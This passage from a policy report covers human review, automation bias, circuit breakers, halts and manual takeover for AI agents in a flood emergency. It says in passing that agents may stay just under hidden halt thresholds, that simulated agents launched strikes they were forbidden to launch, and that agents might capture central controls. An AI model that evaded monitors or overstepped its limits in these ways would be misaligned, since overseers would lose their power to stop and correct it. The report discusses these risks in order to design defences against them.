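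The evacuation alert is the hardest case because people can die whether the default is to send it or to hold it. The county could hold the alert while its agent calls the officer, her deputy and the duty officer of a neighbouring county, and send it if nobody has answered when 30 of the 90 minutes remain. The county should describe this as a slow veto when it asks residents and officials to accept the protocol.

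### How many reviewers a flood needs

Suppose the agents send 120 requests an hour to a shared review desk, and each takes three minutes to review on average. That is 360 minutes of work per hour, enough to fill all of six reviewers' time. Six reviewers are not enough, because requests arrive unevenly and time lost in a quiet spell cannot be recovered.

A standard queue model assumes that requests arrive independently at random (a Poisson process) and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean wait is then

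C·s / (n − a)

where *n* is the number of reviewers, *a* is the number whom the work would keep fully busy (6), *s* is the mean review time (3 minutes), and *C* is the chance that a new request finds every reviewer occupied. With seven reviewers, C is 0.61 and the mean wait is 1.8 minutes.

| Reviewers | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait | Mean wait plus review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Soon all of them | Grows by 12 minutes every hour | Does not settle |
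| 6 | Nearly all, over time | Does not settle | Does not settle |
| 7 | 61% | 1.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 8 | 36% | 0.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 9 | 20% | 0.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

Reviewing the substation shutdown is worthwhile only if it takes less than 3.7 minutes. That requires at least eight reviewers, and eight would only just meet the limit. Those eight would be idle a quarter of the time, which a budget office may mistake for waste.

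With five reviewers, the desk completes 100 requests an hour and the backlog grows by 20. After three hours, 60 requests are waiting and a new one waits 36 minutes. After six and a half hours, the wait is about 78 minutes, and reviewing the evacuation alert is no longer worth the delay. No alarm signals this, even though every reviewer has worked at full speed throughout.

Urgent requests should go first, although the others then wait even longer. Sending reviewers fewer requests shortens the wait for all of them. If fixed rules could safely settle a third of the requests, the five reviewers would receive 80 an hour and the mean wait would be 1.7 minutes, slightly shorter than with seven reviewers handling all 120.

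Many US emergency agencies have one employee or none. If one reviewer takes three minutes per request, requests wait an average of 3 minutes when 10 arrive per hour and 27 minutes when 18 do. A small agency can share a review desk with neighbouring agencies, but the shared reviewers need authority from each agency.

Real floods of requests are worse than in the model, because one trigger sends many at once and tired people slow down. The three-minute figure also needs measuring. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* for keeping people in charge of language-model agents, but they acknowledge that researchers mostly measure the agents' accuracy and rarely measure the time and effort the work demands of people.

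Five reviewers could keep up with 120 requests if they spent two minutes on each. A supervisor who watches only the backlog will see that as an improvement, even if reviewers used to spend a third minute checking the gauge.

### Why reviewers accept bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (errors of omission).

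*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

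In the valley, reviewing the evacuation alert is worthwhile only if the officer catches more than 26% of false activations. An officer who resisted bad advice only as well as the inexperienced readers would catch fewer than that, while one who did as well as the most experienced readers would catch more. The comparison is loose, because a flood officer sees different evidence and the researchers made the suggestions wrong unusually often.

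*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. About 70% of the physicians chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

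This trial cannot show whether doctors do better with an imperfect model or alone, because the comparison group received perfect advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure their accuracy without advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but incorrect advice reduced accuracy to below the unaided level.

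*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on work like their own. Motivation and expertise probably help, then, but they did not fully protect the radiologists, and an emergency manager may see a major flood only once in her career.

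Researchers have tested several remedies for automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A green light could still mislead an officer if all the models make the same mistake, which they often do.

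Officers can also record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance according to *Trusting the Tool*. This takes time, so it fits the alert better than the substation. It also lets the county measure bias directly, as the rate at which people abandon a correct first judgment for an incorrect recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure. The same paper finds the evidence on time pressure inconclusive, so giving officers more time may not by itself eliminate the bias.

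Rejecting a request should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction required extra work. A form that requires a written reason only when the officer says no would have the same effect. The agent should make its claims easy to check rather than explain them at length, because long explanations can increase over-reliance. "Gauge 2 reads 5.1 metres", with a link to the live reading, is more useful than a fluent paragraph about flood risk.

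### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who assessed the losses for the Army, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

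On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radar missile, and the aircraft did not respond to an electronic identification request. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) shows how little information the Patriot crew had. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot computer's criteria covered radar-homing missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq had. The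 Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant them to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired once it was ready. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

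The second look had turned a preparatory order into an approval. In the valley, when an engineer reconnects the spillway gate motors after maintenance, that step must not also approve a pending request to open the gates. Approval needs a separate command that names the action and that no other step can trigger by accident.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor fit for this war. It suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 coalition flights. With so many flights, even a very low error rate could lead the system to hit a friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because Patriot engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or casualties.

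An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the F/A-18 order, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), traces the crews' excessive trust to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this warning. Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the other two investigations also criticise the training or the level of automation.

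After the second loss, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its authorisation for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley writes that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

Patriot followed fixed rules, but most of these failures concerned people's training, information and orders, so they are just as relevant to officers who review a language model's requests. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that fluent, confident wording may make people even more trusting, though the studies it identified did not test this directly.

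### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes high tension at the time over new American missiles planned for Europe. The satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov judged the warning false, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

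Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system from working on its software, and the Soviet Union had put it into service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Physics Today reports that ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual, although it could have detected missiles only some minutes after the satellites.

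Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it, and Soviet leaders would have decided what to do. He had no button to press, and the popular story that he saved the world by refusing to press one goes beyond the evidence. Accounts differ on exactly what he told his superiors and when, and specialists disagree about what a different report would have caused. Some believe that frightened leaders with minutes to decide would have retaliated. Others point out that Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack before responding and would probably have waited for other evidence.

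The well-supported part of the account is that Petrov had grounds to doubt a machine and acted on them. He could consult a second source, and calling the warning false was part of his job. The Patriot crews had less information and had learned to trust the computer. Still, Petrov's case is famous because he was right. His argument from the small number of missiles would not have exposed the false American warning of 1979, which showed a mass attack, and an officer who dismissed a small but real attack for the same reason would have made a terrible mistake. A duty officer therefore cannot rely on her sense of what a real crisis looks like, and needs a separate source she can check.

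### Whether a person must decide every grave case

Many crisis officials believe that a person must always make the decision when lives are at stake. Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) reports on a panel in the United Arab Emirates. Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the country's National Operations Center, said there that response teams often had 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones. He would automate low-level responses but leave decisions with serious consequences to people. In one case discussed on the panel, operators delayed an interception because civilians were below, which they could do without a rule written in advance for that situation.

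Another panellist, Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador and a former deputy defence minister, said that if a system recommends a wrong decision, the person who presses the button is responsible. Zou and colleagues similarly count it as an advantage that the law can often treat a human supervisor as the responsible party.

Critics see a danger in this. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. US policy has long required "positive human control" of air defence systems, but in Hawley's experience developers and users think little more than "a warm body" at the controls is enough to meet this requirement. Such a person adds delay in every real crisis, catches few errors, and lets the arrangement's designers avoid responsibility.

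The critics are right about nominal approval, but their argument does not justify removing people from decisions they can make well. The officials on the panel described their experience but gave no error rates, so we can't tell whether 90 seconds was enough for sound decisions. For a grave action, an agency should either give the reviewer the five things she needs or stop claiming that a person makes the decision.

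If the review window is too short, a person can sometimes decide earlier. When forecasters predict heavy rain, the water authority's engineer could authorise one specific gate opening for the next 12 hours, to go ahead only if readings reach stated levels and the river road is already closed. She could take that night's river and road conditions into account, which the people who signed the protocol could not do, though she would know less than someone deciding at the moment of the trigger. Where deciding earlier is also impossible, the officials who set the staffing and the time limits should answer for errors that no reviewer had a realistic chance to catch.

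### The duty of oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns part of this into law for "high-risk" systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

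The Act requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the power to veto an action may be enough. It does not generally require approval before each action, though for some remote biometric identification two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It sets no staffing level or maximum wait, but an agency whose requests wait 78 minutes would find it hard to call its oversight effective.

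Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches or prioritizes emergency services, and AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If the valley were in the EU, its agents would fall into different groups.

| Agent | Probable position under the Act |
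|---|---|
| Hospital network's agent, which diverts ambulances | High-risk, as emergency dispatch |
| County's agent, if it only drafts and sends the alert | Unclear, since the list does not name public alerts |
| County's agent, if it also classifies emergency calls | High-risk |
| Water authority's and grid operator's fixed-rule agents | Outside the Act, which does not treat software that only executes rules written by people as AI |
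| A language model that controls a substation's protection | High-risk, as a safety component |

An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a weapon like Patriot.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

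Agencies that sign a protocol now should not wait for those dates or treat the Act as a complete standard. The Act covers the agent that redirects ambulances, but it probably doesn't cover the fixed-rule agent that opens the spillway gates, even though that agent can drown people. The agencies should decide who reviews each action based on the harm it can do, whatever kind of software carries it out.

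## Limits, halts and the return to manual control

Some requests for review will go unanswered during a flood, and people will approve some actions that turn out to be wrong. The protocol therefore needs limits that hold even when nobody yet understands what is happening. The table lists five devices in the order they would act.

| Device | Who may use it | What it bounds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
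| Cap on size or rate | The agencies set it; a duty officer may lower it at any time | Harm done before anyone responds | The crisis needs a larger action |
| Authority that lapses | A named officer renews it | How long an agent acts unsupervised | The officer renews it out of habit, or cannot be reached |
| Compulsory delay | The agencies set it; a duty officer may extend it | The number of steps before a person can react | It ends before the last step has had any visible effect |
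| Tiered halt | Each agency, for its own agents | The number of agents still acting | One agency stops while others carry on |
| Manual control | The agency that owns the equipment | Everything the agent does | Too few people know how to take over |

### Caps on size and rate

Suppose the grid operator's agent has switched off the riverside substation and goes on to its neighbours, cutting 20 MW of customers' load per minute. If it takes eight minutes to reach a person, 160 MW is lost before anyone can order a halt. A cap of 60 MW binds after three minutes and saves the other 100 MW. The largest loss before review is

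min(cap, rate × time to reach a person)

A slower rate also reduces the loss, but only a cap on the total still works when nobody answers.

| Limit | Load lost if a person answers after 8 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 MW | 600 MW |
| Rate of 5 MW per minute | 40 MW | 150 MW |
| Total of 60 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| Both | 40 MW | 60 MW |

A badly worded cap can allow larger cuts than the agencies intended. If the limit is 60 MW per clock hour, an agent can cut 60 MW just before three o'clock and another 60 MW just after, so the agencies should measure cuts over the previous 60 minutes instead. If three agents each have a 60 MW cap, they can cut 180 MW in total.

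A cap can also block an action the crisis requires, such as the 1,500 MW cut that might have prevented the blackout of August 2003. The protocol should let an officer approve a larger, prepared cut with a single answer. It should also exempt the relays that protect equipment from short circuits, because they must act in a fraction of a second.

Software must check the cap before each action reaches the equipment. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lacked such a check on 1 August 2012. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers, and the old code there kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million.

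The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, it would have passed $2 million in about a second, so only an automatic limit could have acted quickly enough.

For the next 45 minutes, Knight's staff could still have saved most of the money by halting the system. They had no procedure for such an incident, and the system kept trading while they looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. A duty officer therefore needs permission to disconnect an agent before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

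### Lapsing authority and compulsory delays

The grid operator could let its agent's authority to cut load expire every 30 minutes unless an officer renews it, much as some trains brake automatically if the driver lets go of a pedal. An agent that goes wrong just after a renewal would still have almost 30 minutes, in which it could cut 600 MW if no cap limited it. Expiry is therefore a second safeguard, for errors that stay below the cap.

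The renewal request should list what the agent has done since the last one, or a busy officer will approve it without reviewing it. When the authority lapses, the agent should lose permission to start new actions but keep maintaining those already under way. Otherwise, a telephone network failure that prevents renewal could stop the pumps at the height of the storm.

A compulsory delay makes an agent wait between steps. If the grid operator's agent has to wait four minutes after each cut of 20 MW, it cuts only 40 MW in the first eight minutes. The delay has to be longer than the time a step takes to show its effect. If released water takes 40 minutes to reach the town, an agent that waits ten minutes between steps will open the gates four times before it can measure the effect of the first opening.

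A five-second pause in trading seems to have helped during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. An automated program was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) and had sold about 35,000 by 2:45 pm. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the regulators' staff report, quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash* (2010).

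The seller's program continued after the pause, until 2:51, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports. But the pause gave other traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, according to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange. The timing supports this explanation, though nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause. An advisory committee to the regulators thought a five-second pause might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

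Trading in individual shares was still disrupted by a second shortage of buyers, which had begun at about 2:45, and some shares sold for one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trade in a falling share, but other exchanges kept trading the same share at full speed. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch made the crash worse. The valley's agencies face a similar problem if the hospital network pauses its ambulance agent while the county's agent keeps sending it patients.

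### What markets have learned from tiered halts

US exchanges also have a halt for the whole market, introduced after share prices fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. It did not take effect during the flash crash because the Dow Jones share index was down about 9%, short of the 10% threshold, and the rules did not allow a first-level halt after 2:30 pm anyway. This history comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared for the SEC.

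After the crash, regulators lowered the market-wide triggers and introduced limits for individual securities. Under these limits, described in the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, exchanges block trades outside a moving price band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for five minutes.

On 24 August 2015 this rule produced 1,278 halts. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Those products averaged more than three halts each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none. Many of the stocks the funds held had not yet opened for trading, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth. A fund of Nasdaq stocks also swung sharply even though all its stocks had opened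 on time, so missing prices were only part of the explanation.

In *US Equity Market Structure* (2015), BlackRock, which issues such funds itself, counted 773 halts for rising prices and 505 for falling ones. The exchanges later agreed to centralise each reopening at the exchange that lists the security to reduce repeated pauses, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan* (2017). A halt rule for agents must likewise specify what information they need before they restart.

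China's market-wide circuit breaker was in force for four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. Trading stopped at 1:12 pm and the market closed at 1:33, six minutes after it reopened, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*. On 7 January the index reached the second limit one minute after trading resumed, the German broadcaster DW reported. The regulator suspended the mechanism that night.

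Many observers blamed a *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in and so push prices towards the trigger. The regulator's spokesman denied that the mechanism was the main reason for the slump but said its negative effect had outweighed its positive one, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Two days of trading cannot show how much of the selling the rule caused, because prices were already falling.

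The design gave traders a good reason to rush, because once the market reopened after a 5% fall, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close it until the next day. The United States had made a similar mistake in October 1997, when the first halt came after a fall of 4.54% and the second closed the market at about 7%. The industry concluded that the triggers were too low and too close together and might have added to the selling.

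The current US triggers are market falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day. The 7% trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no magnet effect (a rush to sell as a trigger nears) at 7% or 13%, partly because prices fell further after each halt but settled short of 13%. This is stronger evidence against a rush towards 13% than against one towards 7%. On three of the four days, the halt came within six minutes of the opening, once after a single second, which left little time for a rush to develop.

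In 2020, the stock exchanges halted trading automatically, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange waited to hear of each halt on a conference call before stopping its futures by hand. This made it about a minute late each time, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime. An agent that cuts 20 MW per minute would cut another 20 MW during such a delay.

The market record supports setting the valley's tiers far apart and sending the halt signal directly to every agency's software. Traders can usually withstand a 15-minute halt, but a flooded district may not survive that long without pumps, so the record is little help in judging whether stopping is safe.

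### Tiered halts for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for halting large numbers of AI agents. The agents would trade services inside a controlled market, and software would monitor it for warning signs such as a sudden increase in transactions, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The first response would be local, such as a higher price per transaction or a limit on how often particular agents can act. The last would be to pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

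The proposal is untested, and Tomašev and colleagues write that many of its measures still need development. It also assumes a central operator, which the valley lacks, so the agencies would have to agree on who may halt what, as in this example.

| Tier | What stops | Who orders it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One kind of action | Software, automatically | The agent reaches its cap |
| 2 | One agent | Its own duty officer, within two minutes of a signed request from any agency | The agent acts outside its permissions |
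| 3 | Every agent that uses a suspect source | Each agency, after a signed warning from the source's owner | The gauge readings are false |
| 4 | All new actions under the protocol | Any two duty officers together | Agents in two agencies malfunction at once |

The signatures matter because an intruder could otherwise disable the valley's flood defences by asking for a halt. Requiring two officers for the fourth tier reduces that danger but makes a justified halt slower.

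A halt should withdraw a language-model agent's access to gates, switches and message systems, because telling the agent to stop is not enough. Agents in Xu and colleagues' simulations launched strikes they had been forbidden to launch. The halt must also stop any work the agent has delegated, which is why Tomašev and colleagues call for reliable tracking of delegated tasks. If a hospital's agent has already asked a private ambulance company's agent for six vehicles, halting only the hospital's agent leaves those vehicles on the road.

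#### Whether to hide the thresholds

Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the conditions for a halt from the agents. They expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. Suppose the software halts any agent that sends more than 60 requests a minute. An agent that has learned this limit can send 59 indefinitely. If the software instead picks a random limit between 40 and 60 each hour, an agent sending 59 will exceed it about 95% of the time.

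One argument for publishing the thresholds is that people cannot challenge a rule they have never seen. Secret thresholds could hide a mistake, or let whoever runs the system stop a rival's agents and spare its own. Tomašev and colleagues recognise a related danger, that powerful interests or the agents themselves could capture the central controls and disable or misuse them. Other agencies also need the thresholds for planning. To work out which of its clinics might lose power, the hospital has to know that the grid operator's agent will stop at 60 MW.

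The two sides are partly arguing about different thresholds. The agencies should publish any limit that determines what happens to residents or to another agency, such as the 60 MW cap. Knowing this cap does not help an agent evade it, because other software enforces it. Thresholds for detecting suspicious behaviour can stay hidden from the agents if an independent auditor holds a copy and the agencies disclose the threshold after each halt. An agent that sets off several halts can still estimate the threshold.

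A published deadline may also change what an agent does, as deadlines did in Payne's war games. An agent should therefore gain nothing by acting before its authority lapses, which is another reason to keep the cap on its total.

### Handing control to people

A halt transfers work to people, possibly at the worst moment. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. This was a reasonable response to unreliable data, but it left the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not been trained to do. They stalled the aircraft and never recognised the stall, according to the 2012 report of France's accident investigation bureau. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

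The valley's water authority should first check whether it has enough people to run the pumps by hand. If the district has 12 pumps and a technician needs ten minutes to reach and start each one, two technicians need an hour, but the review window for the pumps is only ten minutes. The authority can keep simple float switches to control the pumps, or take over a few pumps at a time while the agent runs the rest.

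The person who takes over needs to know the current settings, unfinished tasks, which data may be wrong, and what the agent has promised other agencies. The equipment should also hold its position during the switch. If the gates are 20% open and the manual dial is set to zero, switching to manual could close them. Engineers avoid this with *bumpless transfer*, in which the manual control starts from the current setting.

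None of this works if manual control depends on the same network or login as the agent. The engineer needs a separate way to move the gates, and she needs to have used it before.

### Safe states and the order of standing down

A *safe state* is the condition in which equipment and services can be left when agents stop acting. It is often neither a full shutdown nor normal operation, and it may not stay safe for long. The times in the table are invented.

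| Action | Safe state after a halt | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| District pumps | Running, under float switches | Until the backup power runs out |
| Hospital generators | Running | 48 hours of fuel |
| Substation | Off until an engineer inspects it | As long as the hospital has fuel |
| Ambulances | Vehicles with patients finish their journeys; a dispatcher takes new calls | Until calls exceed what the dispatcher can handle |
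| Evacuation alert | In force until an officer changes it | 30 minutes before residents need an update |
| Spillway gates | Held at their present position | 2 hours if the reservoir is still rising |

No gate position is safe indefinitely. Closing the gates could endanger the dam, and leaving them open keeps the river high beside the levee. The system should therefore call the water authority's engineer as soon as it halts and show her when the two hours end.

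The agencies also have to stand down in the right order. An agency should withdraw a service only after those who rely on it have confirmed that they have a replacement. After a flood, or a false activation that went far enough to cause all six actions, the order could be:

1. The water authority's engineer lowers the gates in steps, and the pumps keep running.
2. The grid operator inspects the substation and restores power in stages, because heaters and refrigerators that have been off all draw power at once.
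3. The hospital network confirms that mains power has been steady for 30 minutes and stops its generators.
4. Dispatchers send ambulances to the riverside hospital again once it reports staff, beds and a clear road.
5. The county checks the roads and tells residents that they can return.
6. The pumps stop at the lower river threshold.

If the hospital stopped its generators when the gauge fell, rather than when mains power returned, it would have no power. Markets use a similar sequence after a market-wide halt. Since October 2020, index futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a price to guide them.

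### Withdrawing a message

Equipment can stay in a safe state, but people keep acting on a message after the sender knows it is false. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency falsely warned the state's residents of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to issue a correction. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, reported on the case in April 2018.

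| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 am | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill; the recording includes both "exercise" and "this is not a drill" |
| 8:07 | A warning officer who believes the attack is real sends a live alert to phones and broadcasters |
| 8:10 | The agency's head has confirmed with the US military that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but tells phone users nothing |
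| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones |

The alert was a human error, though the system's design made the error easier to make. One person could send a live alert alone, and the software showed the same confirmation prompt for a test as for a real warning. The agency took three minutes to establish that there was no missile, but another 35 to tell everyone who had received the alert. It had no correction ready, and staff consulted FEMA about how to send one. Afterwards the agency prepared a correction template and required two people to send an alert.

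The county should write a correction for each alert before it signs the protocol, and name an officer who can send it without further approval. The correction should go to the same phones by the same route as the alert. Halting the county's agent must leave that route open to the officer, or the halt will delay the correction.

People who have already left home need more than the word "cancelled". If the gates are open, residents on the river road should continue to higher ground even though the original flood reading was false. The correction therefore has to depend on what the other agencies have done, and a person should approve it, because cancelling a true warning by mistake could be deadlier than sending a false one.

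Agents also need corrections, and the Common Alerting Protocol has a "Cancel" message that identifies the alert it withdraws. An agent that receives one should call off any action it has not yet begun, forward the cancellation to every agent it sent the alert to, and ask a person whether to reverse what it has already done. The county's officer can then phone any agency whose agent has not confirmed the cancellation within two minutes.

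## Testing the protocol and deciding whether to accept it

In the first draft of the flood protocol, the water authority's agent starts the pumps and the grid operator's agent cuts their power. If each agency tested only its own agent, both agents could pass every test and the pumps would still stop in every real flood. Reid and colleagues warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that such failures often appear only after several rounds of interaction. The agencies therefore have to test the protocol as a whole.

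They should begin with tests that cannot hurt anyone, to find most faults while mistakes do little harm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, recommends moving from simulation to isolated testing, then a pilot, then monitored use. The table adapts this order to the valley.

| Test | What the agencies do | What it can find | What it misses |
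|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | Compare the written rules | Contradictions and deadlocks | Connections that nobody wrote down |
| Dependency map | Trace what each action changes and what each service needs | Hidden connections, such as the pumps' power supply | How strong and how fast the effects are |
| Simulation with faults | Run the agents in a model of the valley and break parts of it | Cascades and bad responses to wrong data | Anything the model leaves out |
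| Shadow run | Let the agents read live data and record what they would do | False activations on ordinary days | The effects of actions, because the agents take none |
| Joint exercise | Have all four agencies respond to a simulated flood | Missed calls, unclear authority, slow halts | Rare failures, and the behaviour of people taken by surprise |
| Limited live use | Let the agents take a few reversible actions | Faults in real equipment | Failures that appear only in a severe flood |

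### Checking the rules and mapping the connections

Suppose the grid operator's agent waits for a meter to show that the hospital's generators are running, but the generators start only when mains power fails. Each agency would wait for the other, and the substation would still be live when the water reached it. A desk check can find this deadlock. For fixed rules, software can try every combination of conditions (20 yes-or-no conditions give about a million). For a language-model agent, software cannot list every possible action but can check the limits placed around the agent.

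Neither agency wrote down that the pumps depend on the substation, so a desk check would miss this, and someone has to trace the cable to find it. A dependency map lists what each service needs and which actions could take those things away.

| Service | What it needs | Action that could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| District pumps | Power from the riverside substation | Switching off the substation |
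| Evacuation | The river road | Opening the gates, if the release floods the road |
| Hospital generators | Fuel deliveries after 48 hours | Opening the gates, if lorries use the same road |
| Review by duty officers | The mobile phone network | Sending the alert, if thousands of people phone at once |

The map should also show which actions can set off other triggers, as when one hospital's ambulance diversion sets off the next hospital's. Opening the gates does not affect the flood trigger, because the gauge is upstream of the reservoir. If the agencies moved the gauge downstream of the dam, each release would raise the reading and could trigger another release.

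Texas had a similar hidden connection in February 2021. During extreme cold, the grid operator ERCOT ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 MW to prevent a total blackout. Some cuts hit facilities that produced or processed natural gas, which many power plants burned. ERCOT had not anticipated this, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) explains that nobody knows how much gas production the cuts stopped, because the cold was also causing power failures and many critical gas facilities had never been identified as critical.

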